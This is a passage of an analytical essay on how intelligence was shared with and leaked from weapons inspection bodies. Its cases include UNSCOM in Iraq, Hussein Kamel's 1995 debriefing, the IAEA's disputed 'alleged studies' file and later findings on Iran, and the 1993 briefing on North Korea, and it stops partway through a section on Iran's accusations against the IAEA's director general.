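Official denials tended to be narrower than they sounded. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noticed that the State Department denied working with UNSCOM "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". That left open the possibility that an operation with a proper purpose had also produced information useful for undermining the regime. Butler said more categorically that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody, and that the claim that he had handed over an intelligence function to the Americans was completely false. Ritter said that Butler had approved handing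 over the function. Ekeus insisted that the programme had been under UN control in his time, and Ritter agreed.

Ritter and the officials still disagreed about why the Americans took over. The officials said the aim was to protect the inspectors. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could have the intelligence to itself. He also said that UNSCOM had not received a single briefing from the new system by the time he resigned in August 1998. The officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. Both statements may be accurate, since Butler and Duelfer could have been receiving material that Ritter never saw.

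The most serious charge is that military planners used inspectors' findings to choose bombing targets. In December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the headquarters of the units that UNSCOM had been studying and the home of Abid Hamid Mahmud, who ran both the concealment system and Saddam's personal security. Ritter believed that planners had used his team's findings because bombs hit two buildings at a barracks in Tikrit that, he said, only his inspectors had ever entered. The journalist Seymour Hersh went further. In a New Yorker passage that Hamre quotes, Hersh wrote that once American technicians controlled the intercepts, they concentrated on Saddam's movements in the hope of killing him.

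Butler doubted that the Pentagon would have relied on any single source for its targets. American officials told TIME that the intercepts could help with targeting but had added little to the resources already directed at Iraq. Nobody outside the targeting staff could tell from a list of what was hit whether the intercepts had helped choose the targets, since the headquarters of Saddam's security services would have been on an American target list with or without UNSCOM.

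Several people who talked to the press had their own motives. Ritter was defending himself after news of an espionage investigation into him leaked. Officials in Washington suspected that staff close to the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had leaked the first reports to get rid of Butler, whom Iraq, Russia and China detested. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, pointed out that the Post had published the name "Shake the Tree" on 12 October 1998 but withheld details of the eavesdropping at the CIA's request.

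Kay thought Ritter's disclosures had in effect finished UNSCOM, though he held that Iraq had done more than anyone to undermine it. Ritter put most of the blame on Washington, reasoning that Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for seven years without destroying the commission. The inspectors had left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the bombing and before the first reports of spying, and Iraq would not let them back. Governments that already wanted a milder system could then use the reports as a strong argument against restoring the old one.

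### Hussein Kamel's evening in Amman

The inspections of 1996 grew out of a defector's evidence. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's military industries, including its banned weapons programmes. He fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. On the evening of 22 August, he spoke for about three hours with Ekeus, a Professor Zifferero of the IAEA, and Nikita Smidovich, a Russian member of UNSCOM's staff, who took notes. The UN has a 15-page record of the conversation, UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995).

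The interpreter came from the court of the King of Jordan, and the notes do not record why. An outsider was a sensible choice if the visitors worried about informers among UN staff, but it also meant that someone from another government's royal household heard every question and answer. According to Lynch, UN officials suspected Iraq of learning about inspectors' movements from Iraqi officials assigned to the UN. The notes contain no remark by Kamel about Iraqi agents around UNSCOM. His closest remark was speculation that a German middleman in Iraq's chemical weapons programme, whom UNSCOM had met, was working there for a foreign power. Smidovich's notes are an English summary, not a full transcript, and at one point they record only that Kamel "mumbled something in Arabic".

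His most important statement was that Iraq had no banned weapons left. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he said, and he claimed to have ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He said Iraq had kept the means to start again, including blueprints on microfiche, moulds for missile parts, computer disks and two disassembled or hidden missile launchers. He also said that staff of the military industries had taken documents home, and predicted "a new war of searches".

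This is much less than the "vast arsenal" that Frontline's narrator later credited Kamel with revealing. Other evidence supports him at least on missiles. Iraq had imported 819 from the Soviet Union, and by 1999 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of them. He was less reliable on the nuclear programme. When Zifferero mentioned that the Iraqi government had admitted to a crash project, after August 1990, to make a bomb from reactor fuel, Kamel said this was not true. A government has little reason to invent such a confession, and the Iraqi nuclear scientist Khidir Hamza later described the same project to Frontline.

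The notes also show how much an interviewer can give away. Ekeus opened the discussion of biological weapons by showing Kamel a diagram of Iraq's programme. When Kamel said there had been very few biological missile warheads, Ekeus asked "25?" and Kamel said yes. Smidovich told him which company had ordered gyroscope parts in Britain for Iraq, and revealed that UNSCOM had a copy of an agreement between Iraq and Ukraine. Zifferero suggested the name of a uranium enrichment site, and Kamel accepted it. Such an answer is poor corroboration, because the inspectors could not tell whether he had already known the name or had merely agreed.

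Nothing suggests that Kamel was a plant, but if he had been, Baghdad would have learned from those three hours what the inspectors knew about every one of its programmes. Six months later he returned to Iraq, after Saddam promised that he and his family would be safe. Frontline's *A Defector's Revelations* recounts that within days he was dead, along with his brother, father, sister and her children. Iraqi security officers still had the chance, in those few days, to ask him what the UN had wanted to know.

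### A forged page, and the man it was addressed to

Zifferero had brought to Amman the first page of a letter that the IAEA had received by fax in April 1995, supposedly written to Kamel by a member of a special committee. Kamel immediately called it false. He said that the opening phrase and something in the upper right-hand corner were wrong, and that nobody would have written to him in such detail. Zifferero replied that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion.

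Each side had its own reasons for the verdict, which makes it stronger than either opinion alone. Secrecy normally prevents this kind of check, but here the inspectors had found the supposed recipient, who knew what such letters looked like and had just broken with the government, which might have wanted to protect itself.

They did not establish who had forged it. Kamel doubted that Iraqi intelligence had done it and thought it might be Egyptian. Zifferero then told him that Khidir Hamza was "related to this document", without explaining how, and Kamel called Hamza a professional liar. Kamel's opinion of a former subordinate proves little about the fax. Zifferero may have helped to test the document by naming Hamza, but he also revealed Hamza's connection with an IAEA report to Kamel, who was back in Baghdad within six months.

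### Iraq confessed before it knew what he had said

Iraq began making new disclosures before Kamel had met the UN, although Frontline's interviewees described them as a response to his revelations. On 10 August a White House official told reporters that Kamel came from "the inner-most circle of the regime" (White House, 1995). Baghdad had to assume that he could describe almost any part of the weapons programmes. By 21 August it had withdrawn its end-of-month ultimatum to Ekeus and invited him to visit, according to MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995). Iraqi officials announced that they had discovered crates of hidden documents on Kamel's chicken farm, and they gave UNSCOM about a million pages. Ekeus was already talking about studying the papers from the farm when he met Kamel on 22 August.

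Iraq's leaders had to decide which secrets to confess. Confessing something that Kamel would never have mentioned meant giving it away for nothing, but if they hid something that he did mention, the inspectors would catch them in a new lie, just when some inspectors had been ready to report that Iraq had given up most of its weapons. Because Kamel had run the programmes, the risk of being caught was much greater. Blaming him for the concealment made it easier to confess, though Kamel treated that story as a joke.

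Iraq did not confess to everything. Gellman said that UNSCOM took a long time to work through the crates, and that each set of files lacked the most important material. The papers on biological weapons, for example, covered research but not loading germs into bombs or warheads. Ekeus had learned about that elsewhere, since he told Kamel in Amman that Iraq had filled bombs with biological agents in December 1990.

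The inspectors gained because Iraq had to guess what Kamel had told them, whereas in the earlier example of a probing report, a government gained by making inspectors react. Reuters' *United Nations (U.N.) Official in Charge of Eliminating Iraq's Weapons of Mass* (1995) shows Ekeus speaking to reporters in Amman the day after the meeting, so Baghdad knew that Kamel had talked but not exactly what he had said. A treaty body could hardly produce the same effect with an anonymous report, because Kamel frightened Iraq only once it knew who he was and what he had had access to. An engineer who reports while living in her own country has to keep both her identity and her access secret from her government to stay alive.

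Keeping the notes confidential also meant that, for months, people who heard Kamel cited in the case for war could not read the rest of his evidence. Nobody in Amman could have foreseen this. President Bush cited Kamel in October 2002, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did so in February 2003, when they argued that Iraq was still a threat. Democracy Now! reported that a Newsweek journalist obtained the UN record only afterwards. In that record, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

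### "One-way only"

In January 1999 the Security Council asked the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, to chair a panel on how to get inspectors back into Iraq. Fourteen of its 20 members, including Duelfer and Smidovich, came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. The panel did not investigate the spying reports, but several of its recommendations seem to respond to them.

The best-known recommendation in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999) is that the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only". Governments could give information to the inspectors, who would judge its credibility and relevance to their mandate and give nothing back. The panel added that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions.

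Other recommendations aimed to reduce the dependence on governments that had made UNSCOM vulnerable. The panel wanted the UN to employ more of the staff itself and borrow fewer from governments, with all of them under enforceable agreements. It also recommended that the inspectors buy their monitoring equipment independently and do more scientific analysis in-house, and it saw advantages in the UN and the IAEA being able to interpret aerial and satellite images themselves. These measures would have done more than the one-way rule to prevent the rigged relay, because the Americans could plant those antennas without receiving any information from UNSCOM, as long as it accepted donated equipment.

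The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, governments created it because of allegations that Western intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return. It recruited its inspectors independently, under UN rules on impartiality, and a College of Commissioners supervised it. Iraqi oil sales under a UN programme funded it, which made it less dependent on donors.

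Despite the rule, UNMOVIC still needed outside help. In November 2002, shortly before inspections resumed, American officials were circulating drafts of an offer of support, which Luti forwarded within the Pentagon (*NSC Papers on Providing Support to UNMOVIC*, 2002). The drafts included a protocol for interviewing Iraqis outside Iraq, where scientists would have less reason to fear their government.

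Intelligence services have reason to object to a one-way rule, because they want to know whether their information was right. If a government's tip leads inspectors to an empty warehouse, the government needs to know whether its source lied, its analysts misread a photograph, or Iraq moved the contents the night before. Without an answer, it may keep trusting a bad source and send inspectors to more empty warehouses. It may also stop sharing information, particularly if it used to get something in exchange, as Israel did.

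The panel accepted part of this objection, allowing in its report that "dialogue with providers may be necessary for clarifications and refinement of assessments". It also expected governments to share more with a body that handled secrets well, which gave them a reason to contribute other than repayment. But the exception for dialogue is hard to keep narrow. Ritter's sessions in Israel were this kind of dialogue. He showed analysts a photograph of a building and told them what UNSCOM knew about it before asking what they could add. Any inspector who goes back to a provider with a question reveals at least which building he is interested in, and after a few questions the provider may be able to guess where the next inspection will be.

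## The IAEA's "alleged studies" file on Iran: accusations the accused could not fully see

In Iraq, the United States decided how much of its intelligence UNSCOM's staff could see. When the IAEA investigated Iran, governments gave documents to the inspectors but restricted what the inspectors could pass on. The dispute began in 2005, when a member state told the agency about papers that appeared to show Iranian engineers working on a nuclear warhead. Iran said the papers were forgeries but that it could not prove this without copies.

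The IAEA (2011) described the papers, which it called the "alleged studies" documentation, in an annex to a regular report on Iran. They came to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. Some concerned "green salt", a uranium compound that a country can turn into gas for enrichment or metal for a bomb. Others covered high explosives, including very fast detonators. A third group dealt with refitting the nose of the Shahab 3, a medium-range missile, to carry a new payload.

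The IAEA did not name the state that supplied the papers. Common Dreams (2008) reported that American intelligence had acquired them in 2004 from a source who was still unknown. Most were electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop.

### What Iran saw and what it received

In August 2007, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan for settling their outstanding questions. Iran quoted two phrases from the plan in a June 2012 note, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012). The IAEA would "provide Iran with access to the documentation it has", and Iran would give its assessment "upon receiving all related documents". An inspector could give Iran access to a document by showing it on a screen, but most people would not say Iran had received it.

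The IAEA presented its material to Iran between February and May 2008. Iran's written answer included a 117-page assessment, delivered on 14 May. The assessment confirmed that some names of people, places and organisations were correct, but dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data. Most of its criticisms concerned form and format. The IAEA (2008) recorded Iran's complaint that it had seen electronic versions of the documents but had no copies, and so could not yet show whether they were forgeries. According to World Nuclear News, the agency found no new information in Iran's replies.

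Iran did not see some important documents. On 13 May 2008, the IAEA acknowledged in writing that it had not given or shown Iran any document linking the green salt project administratively to the other two. Those links mattered because a country might process uranium for a power programme and redesign a missile for an ordinary warhead, but a single office running both would be much harder to explain.

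Iran later cited this letter as proof that the file was incoherent, but the letter reflected only what Iran had seen. By 2011, the IAEA reported that it had since seen documents connecting the uranium work, known as Project 5, with the missile work, Project 111. Iran had assumed that evidence it had not seen did not exist, an easy mistake to make when others chose which pages to show it.

### ElBaradei's complaints

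Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who then headed the IAEA, publicly objected to the restrictions. In the *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* of 2 June 2008, he said much of the information had arrived only in electronic form and that the agency was "unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran". He thought it would clearly help to release documents that gave away nothing useful to a bomb-maker, including those that supposedly linked the three projects.

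He was more direct in September, when a second *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2008) called on the governments concerned to let the agency share their documents with Iran. Iran had not given inspectors all the papers and interviews they had asked for, and he thought it should also explain which parts of the governments' documents were true, which were false and which described work unrelated to nuclear weapons. Iran could have answered much of this without copies, since it had its own staff and records to consult.

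Some member states also accused ElBaradei of withholding information from the Board. In another *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, he said he was "dismayed" by the claims and called them politically motivated and baseless.

### The arguments over copies

Iran's argument was partly about fairness. In a 2012 note, it asked how the IAEA could pursue a country without authenticated original documents and then expect it to prove its innocence. It also quoted views that some states had expressed in a 1995 Board debate, including that safeguards should presume states innocent and should exclude intelligence data. The Board had not adopted these views as rules.

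In a September 2009 letter reported by the International Business Times, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, wrote that the United States had not handed over the original documents because it did not have any. He may have been right if the United States held only electronic files, but that would not make the files forgeries, since someone secretly copying a laptop does not usually take the signed paper versions as well.

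Copies would still have helped Iran. Its officials could have compared reference numbers, signatures and distribution lists with their own archives, as Iran did with at least one document. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), a report strongly critical of the agency, Iran gave the IAEA evidence that handwritten notes on a May 2003 letter did not appear on the original. The notes supposedly connected a private Iranian contractor with the alleged studies. Iran's evidence was a good reason to distrust the notes, but it was not conclusive, because somebody could have written on a photocopy and left the original clean.

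The same notes show why handing over copies is dangerous. Suppose that six offices received the letter and an official in one of them wrote in the margin. If the notes were genuine, Iranian security could use a scan to identify whose copy had leaked, and perhaps who had had access to it. The IAEA could have typed out the contents without the handwriting or layout, but Iran would have had much less to check.

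Iran would also have learned from a complete file what evidence the inspectors lacked. Iraq, by contrast, was still guessing what Hussein Kamel had told the UN when it made new disclosures in August 1995. With the whole file, Iran could have admitted what the documents proved, prepared innocent explanations for anything ambiguous, and denied the rest.

According to Iran, copies of the documents were still in dispute in new talks that began in January 2012. In *Communication dated 12 September 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), which the IAEA circulated, Iran said that the agency agreed in February 2012 to deliver documents but could not do so in June. Iran also said that the agency's negotiators accepted wording in December about delivering "all relevant documents", then went back on the agreement two months later. It blamed instructions from ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano.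 The negotiators may also have been promising something that only the governments supplying the documents could authorise. The IAEA reported only that ten rounds of talks produced no concrete results.

### The risk of revealing a real missile to disprove a false one

IPS, the news agency behind several of the sceptical reports, contrasted the IAEA's handling of the Iranian papers with its earlier work on documents about uranium from Niger, which the American government had used in its case for invading Iraq. The IAEA had compared the form, contents and signatures of the Niger documents with genuine correspondence and exposed them as fabrications. The Iranian papers lacked the security markings expected on secret military documents, but IPS reported that the IAEA seemed unconcerned. Missing markings are suspicious, but less so in working files on a laptop than in formal letters between ministries.

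Another objection concerned the missile drawings, which bore dates in March and April 2003. Global Issues' *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (2010) reported that the drawings showed an older nose shape, when Iran was already developing a new one. Mike Elleman, lead author of a London research institute's study of Iran's missiles, said the redesign must have begun by 2002 at the latest. A foreign forger might not have known about the new shape, but a genuine team might also have started from the missile Iran already had, particularly if the missile's designers did not tell them about its replacement.

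The IAEA wanted to settle the question by comparing the drawings with the real missile. In Global Issues' *Nuclear Agency Demanding Iranian Missile Blueprints* (2009), an official said that if Iran had redesigned the nose of the Shahab 3 for some other purpose, it should "show us some documentation". Iran had written in September 2008 that resolving some of the questions would mean revealing sensitive information about its conventional weapons.

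Iran had a legitimate reason to worry about revealing its missile designs to the inspectors, whether or not the drawings were genuine. A government that wanted to know how the Shahab 3 worked could forge plans for a nuclear version and wait for Iran to produce the real plans in its defence. Nothing in the IAEA's reports suggests that anyone did so. The tactic would resemble a provoked inspection, with blueprints instead of a building as the target. It would work only if the forger could also learn what Iran had shown the inspectors.

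ElBaradei replied that the agency did not want to "pry" into conventional weapons, and that the two sides could agree on arrangements to protect them. Iran was still refusing in 2015, when it told inspectors it could not discuss some of its explosives modelling because of the military applications, the same answer a cheating state would have given.

### Checking the file without relying on the file

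By 2011, besides the original documents, the IAEA had information from more than ten member states, including purchasing records, financial records and details of foreign travel by people who had supposedly taken part. The agency had also studied satellite images and Iranian scientific publications and interviewed several people involved, among them a leading member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran with centrifuges. IPS had reported in 2009 that the agency had made little effort to question the governments that held the documents. The 2011 annex describes several meetings with the state that supplied them, at which inspectors asked about its forensic tests and underlying sources.

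The IAEA concluded that the information was "overall, credible" because the technical details, people, organisations and dates were generally consistent. This is good evidence against a clumsy forgery, because someone inventing a thousand pages would have had to avoid contradictions in the engineering and chronology, and to match records in countries that had never seen the forgery.

It is weaker evidence against forgery by someone careful who had watched Iran for years and built a false story around real people. Iran's admission that some of the names were right does little to rule this out, because a competent forger would have used real names too.

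Information from ten governments is also weaker evidence than it sounds if some of them were repeating what others had told them. The IAEA said its sources were independent. It may have had good reason to say so, but Iran could not check.

A stronger test is to find a detail in the documents that an outsider would have had trouble knowing and check on site whether it exists. The missile papers described workshops that had made components and mock-ups. In September 2015, Iran showed inspectors videos of three of these workshops, and in October it let them visit the two that were still operating. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) confirmed that these were the workshops in the documents, with matching features and capabilities. Whoever wrote the papers therefore knew a good deal about Iranian industry. The visits did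 not show what the workshops had made in 2002 and 2003, and the agency had received nothing else on the missile work since 2011.

Other checks had mixed results. Iran admitted developing the fast detonators but said it had wanted safer explosives, citing five accidents. The IAEA found that the accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. But the agency also acknowledged that such detonators had a growing number of civilian and conventional military uses.

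Inspectors examining the allegations about computer modelling noticed that published Iranian scientific papers shared wording and some numerical values with material supplied by member states. The same scientists may have written both, or a forger may have copied from the papers. But after weighing this overlap with its other information, the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device.

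The green salt process was technically flawed and worse than the one Iran's civilian programme already had. Sceptics could ask why Iran would design an inferior process. A secret military team might have done so if it could not consult the civilian experts.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It had no credible signs of any such work after 2009 or of Iran diverting nuclear material. The agency reached this judgement about the programme from all the evidence together, without certifying each of the thousand pages as authentic.

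### Two sites where the details mattered

At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, Iran learned which building interested the inspectors long before they got inside. Member states had told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel chamber there for explosives experiments. The agency asked to visit in February 2012. Satellite images then showed work that included covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and scraping the surrounding ground. Five other buildings or structures disappeared.

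When Amano entered the building in September 2015, he saw no chamber. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for making explosives there, but samples contained none of the compounds that would indicate long-term storage. The IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. In 2012, Iran had argued that inspectors had already visited Parchin twice in 2005 and that a military base could not keep letting them in.

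Withholding copies of the satellite images would not have prevented Iran's actions at Parchin, because the inspectors had to tell Iran which building they wanted to visit, and that gave it enough notice. Governments that favoured secrecy could still cite Parchin as an example of what an accused state does with advance notice.

Imprecise information caused a different problem at Marivan. In 2011, the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out a large explosives test in 2003 in "the region of" Marivan, a town in western Iran. Iran offered a visit, and complained in its 2012 note that the agency had turned it down. In 2015 the IAEA corrected itself, saying the test had taken place at a location called "Marivan", not near the town. In later correspondence, Iran placed the site's bunker at Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres away. Inspectors who accepted the offer in 2012 might have visited the wrong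 part of the country, so Iran could make the offer safely if it knew the right place.

### The archive that Israel took

The IAEA's Board closed its consideration of the file in December 2015, as part of the diplomacy around that year's nuclear deal. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of Iranian nuclear records, which Israel then shared with the agency. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA has the entire archive.

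The agency reviewed its information in 2018 and 2019 and asked Iran about four places: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Iran had cleared Lavisan-Shian so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that inspectors could not take useful samples there. They found particles of man-made uranium at the other three, which they visited in 2019 and 2020. This was better corroboration than comparing one intelligence report with another, because a laboratory can identify uranium without deciding whether an Israeli document is genuine.

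In November 2024, the Board asked for a full assessment "based on all information available", a phrase quoted in the introduction to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency delivered its report on 31 May 2025. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme, and that Iran had kept material or equipment from it at Turquzabad until 2018. They thought the report did not go far enough, and wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council.

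Some of its findings went well beyond those of 2015. The IAEA had said then that one sign that Iran had made neutron sources, devices that start a bomb's chain reaction, was weaker than it had previously thought. Now it concluded that Iran had drilled and processed uranium for them at least twice in 2003. The agency traced that uranium to about ten kilograms of undeclared metal from a Tehran laboratory. In 2015 it had attributed a possible discrepancy of several kilograms at the same laboratory to measurement uncertainty.

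Iran replied within three days in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It objected that the main assessments came entirely from Israel, an enemy that had sabotaged Iran's facilities, killed its scientists and not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran argued that "all information available" could not include material from such a source. It had made a similar complaint about Israeli information a year earlier, according to ISNA, an Iranian news agency.

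Israel's hostility to Iran justifies checking its evidence closely, but not rejecting it. Governments rarely steal documents from friendly states, so a treaty body that refused information from adversaries would lose much of what it could learn about secret programmes.

Iran's complaint about what it had not seen is more persuasive. It said it had first read several of the claims in the report, including those about the neutron sources and about cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin. It also disputed the authenticity of photographs that supposedly showed neutron detectors at Marivan. If these claims were new, the IAEA's years of questioning Iran about the sites do not answer the complaint. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA found that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents, so Iran may at times have known more about the case than it had officially been told.

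Iran attributed the uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage. This is conceivable, since Israeli agents had broken into a warehouse in Tehran. But in its note, Iran said it had found the supporting clues recently, years after the samples were taken, and promised to provide more documents later.

The IAEA reported that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as material at the Tehran laboratory. That would make sabotage less likely, because a saboteur would have needed uranium that matched Iran's own. Iran replied that it had received no information about the match. If that is true, the agency had not given Iran a chance to examine some of the best evidence against its main defence.

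On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

### North Korea, 1993: showing the pictures

The IAEA had made a different choice with American satellite images of North Korea. North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear centre in 1992 suggested that it had done so several times. Waste from the separation might show how much plutonium it had made, so the inspectors wanted to examine two sites where they thought North Korea had put the waste. North Korea refused, describing the sites as military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

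On 22 February 1993, the director general, Hans Blix, and his staff showed the Board the American images in a closed session. The pictures, taken over several years, showed that North Korea had disguised one waste site and buried the lower floor of a building at the other. Three days later, the Board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in.

The briefing let governments that did not trust Washington examine the evidence for themselves. It was also persuasive because the IAEA's own laboratory results had raised the question before anyone on the Board saw the pictures. But showing the pictures revealed something about how good US satellites were, and North Korea could learn which of its disguises had failed.

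The pictures did not persuade North Korea. It accused the agency of relying on intelligence from a hostile country, kept the sites closed, and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, after talks with the United States. The wider argument about intelligence continued after the briefing, and two years later some states were still asking the Board to exclude it.

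The Board also saw some of the Iranian file in February 2008, when Olli Heinonen, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, presented an organisation chart of the supposed weapons project at a technical briefing. But the chart came from the disputed documents, so anyone who doubted them had reason to doubt the chart too. A sceptical government could check the North Korean images by comparing one year's picture with the next, and by looking for the same buildings in its own satellite photographs if it had any. The United States could also be more open about a satellite than about the Iranian papers, which might have come from someone still living in Iran who could be arrested.

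## States that obtained or sought a treaty body's confidential information

Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained some of the IAEA's confidential documents between 2004 and 2006, Norman and Rasmussen reported in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (The Wall Street Journal, 2022). Iranian officials were reading these documents before Iran began asking the agency for copies of the "alleged studies" papers. In 2018, Russian officers parked a car full of hacking equipment beside the OPCW in The Hague in an attempt to obtain confidential information. China learned which activists were coming to UN meetings in Geneva by asking the UN human rights office.

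### What Iranian officials had in front of them

The IAEA papers were in the archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in January 2018. Iranian officials had written comments on them in Persian and discussed how to respond to the inspectors, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before a visit. They said the papers had been obtained through "intelligence methods."

The most detailed example concerns a plant near Arak that made heavy water, which some reactors use and can help a country produce plutonium. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers*, Iran's intelligence service warned officials to prepare three days before an inspection there. An IAEA document that reached them on 19 May 2004 set out what the agency knew about the site and listed 18 questions it planned to ask. In a handwritten note from another occasion,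 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist widely regarded as the father of the weapons programme, was pressed for an explanation that Iran could give the IAEA, which would want to know why a uranium mining company's closing date had changed.

The warning about Arak may not have come from a leak, because inspectors often tell a state when they are coming. They have much less reason to send the state a summary of what they know.

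The Journal received the documents from the intelligence agency of a country that opposes Iran's nuclear programme. A former IAEA official told the newspaper that the IAEA documents were authentic. He was well placed to recognise an IAEA paper, but less able to judge whether Iranian officials had written the notes in the margins. Neither Iran nor the IAEA would comment. SpaceWar reported that within a week the Israeli prime minister, Naftali Bennett, had published a link to eight files, which he presented as proof of the theft.

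### How advance knowledge spoils an interview

Inspectors often ask about things they already know. Whether the answer is truthful helps them judge how far to trust the speaker on matters they cannot check.

In a hypothetical case, inspectors ask an official 18 questions and already know the answers to five, but he does not know which five. If he tosses a coin before each answer to decide whether to lie, he has a one in 32 chance of telling the truth on all five. If he has read the agency's leaked summary, he knows which five they are and can answer them all truthfully. Inspectors who do not know about the leak will count those answers in his favour and be readier to believe the other 13, which can leave them worse off than if they had set no test.

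Inspectors also question people separately and compare their accounts. Officials who have the questions beforehand can agree on one story and bring documents to support it. They also have three days to prepare the site, for example by emptying a storeroom mentioned in a question.

The list's omissions are also informative. If none of the 18 questions concerns a certain building, the inspectors probably do not know that it matters. MI5 drew similar conclusions from the questions that German spymasters stopped asking, but it had to run double agents for years to collect those questions. Iran could compare the questions with the summary without sending a probing report or revealing anything.

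David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told the Journal that Iran could also volunteer information the IAEA was likely to discover anyway. He called the leak "a serious breach of IAEA internal security", a remark also quoted in Israel Hayom's *Iran used confidential IAEA documents to mislead agency*.

The IAEA's Board still found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005, in the middle of the period when the papers were circulating. Iran may have withheld information that the agency would have obtained if its questions had been better protected, but nobody outside Iran's government can say how much.

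### "Conclusive evidence"

On 31 May 2025, in a report that also covered Lavisan-Shian and three other sites, the IAEA told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The agency said this raised serious concerns about Iran's cooperation and could undermine inspections there. Albright and colleagues wrote that the documents included questions the agency intended to ask in upcoming inspections.

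The director general, Rafael Grossi, took questions about it on 9 June. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* quotes him as saying that the matter "dates to a few years ago". Papers from 2004 are older than that phrase suggests, so he may have been speaking loosely or may have meant a later collection. The date matters because if Iran was still reading the agency's papers after 2018, it could have seen the questions about Turquzabad and Varamin before inspectors asked them.

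A reporter asked whether these were Iranian documents that Israel had seized and passed to the agency. Grossi said no, and said the IAEA had received documents from member states and made its own assessments. His answer does not rule out that Israel was one of those states.

Iran called the accusation slander, made without any proof or document. In the note that the IAEA circulated on 3 June, Iran said it would keep raising the matter until the agency withdrew the charge. Iran again complained that it could not see the evidence against it, but the usual reason for withholding evidence was weaker this time. If the charge was true, Iran already had the documents and would have learned nothing new about the inspectors' plans from seeing a page. As with the "alleged studies" papers, however, Iranian security might have learned from marks on a copy whose papers had leaked.

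How Iran got the documents is still unknown. An official in Vienna may have sold them, or hackers may have copied them from a computer. A member state's diplomats may also have passed them on, since the agency's confidential reports to the Board often reach the press within hours. But far fewer people should see a list of questions for one inspection than a report to 35 governments, so a leak from the inspectors' own department is more likely. Inspectors also carry papers and laptops to the countries they inspect and leave them in hotel rooms. If Iran got the documents that way, vetting the agency's staff would not have prevented it.

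### Iran's case against the director general

Iran made the opposite accusation in the same weeks. Early in June 2025 its intelligence ministry said it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. On 12 June, the day the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, the Iranian outlet IranView24 published the first of them. State media said the documents showed that Grossi had cooperated fully with Israel, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). The Fars news agency said he had followed Israel's orders.

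The published papers fall well short of that. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* described two of them. In one, Israel asks to meet Grossi, then chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules. The request mentions "recent developments", which Iranian media took to mean an Iranian missile test. In the other, Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, Merav Zafary-Odiz, discusses a conference panel with someone called Ali at the University of Washington. IranView24 claimed that Ali worked for the IAEA but offered no evidence.

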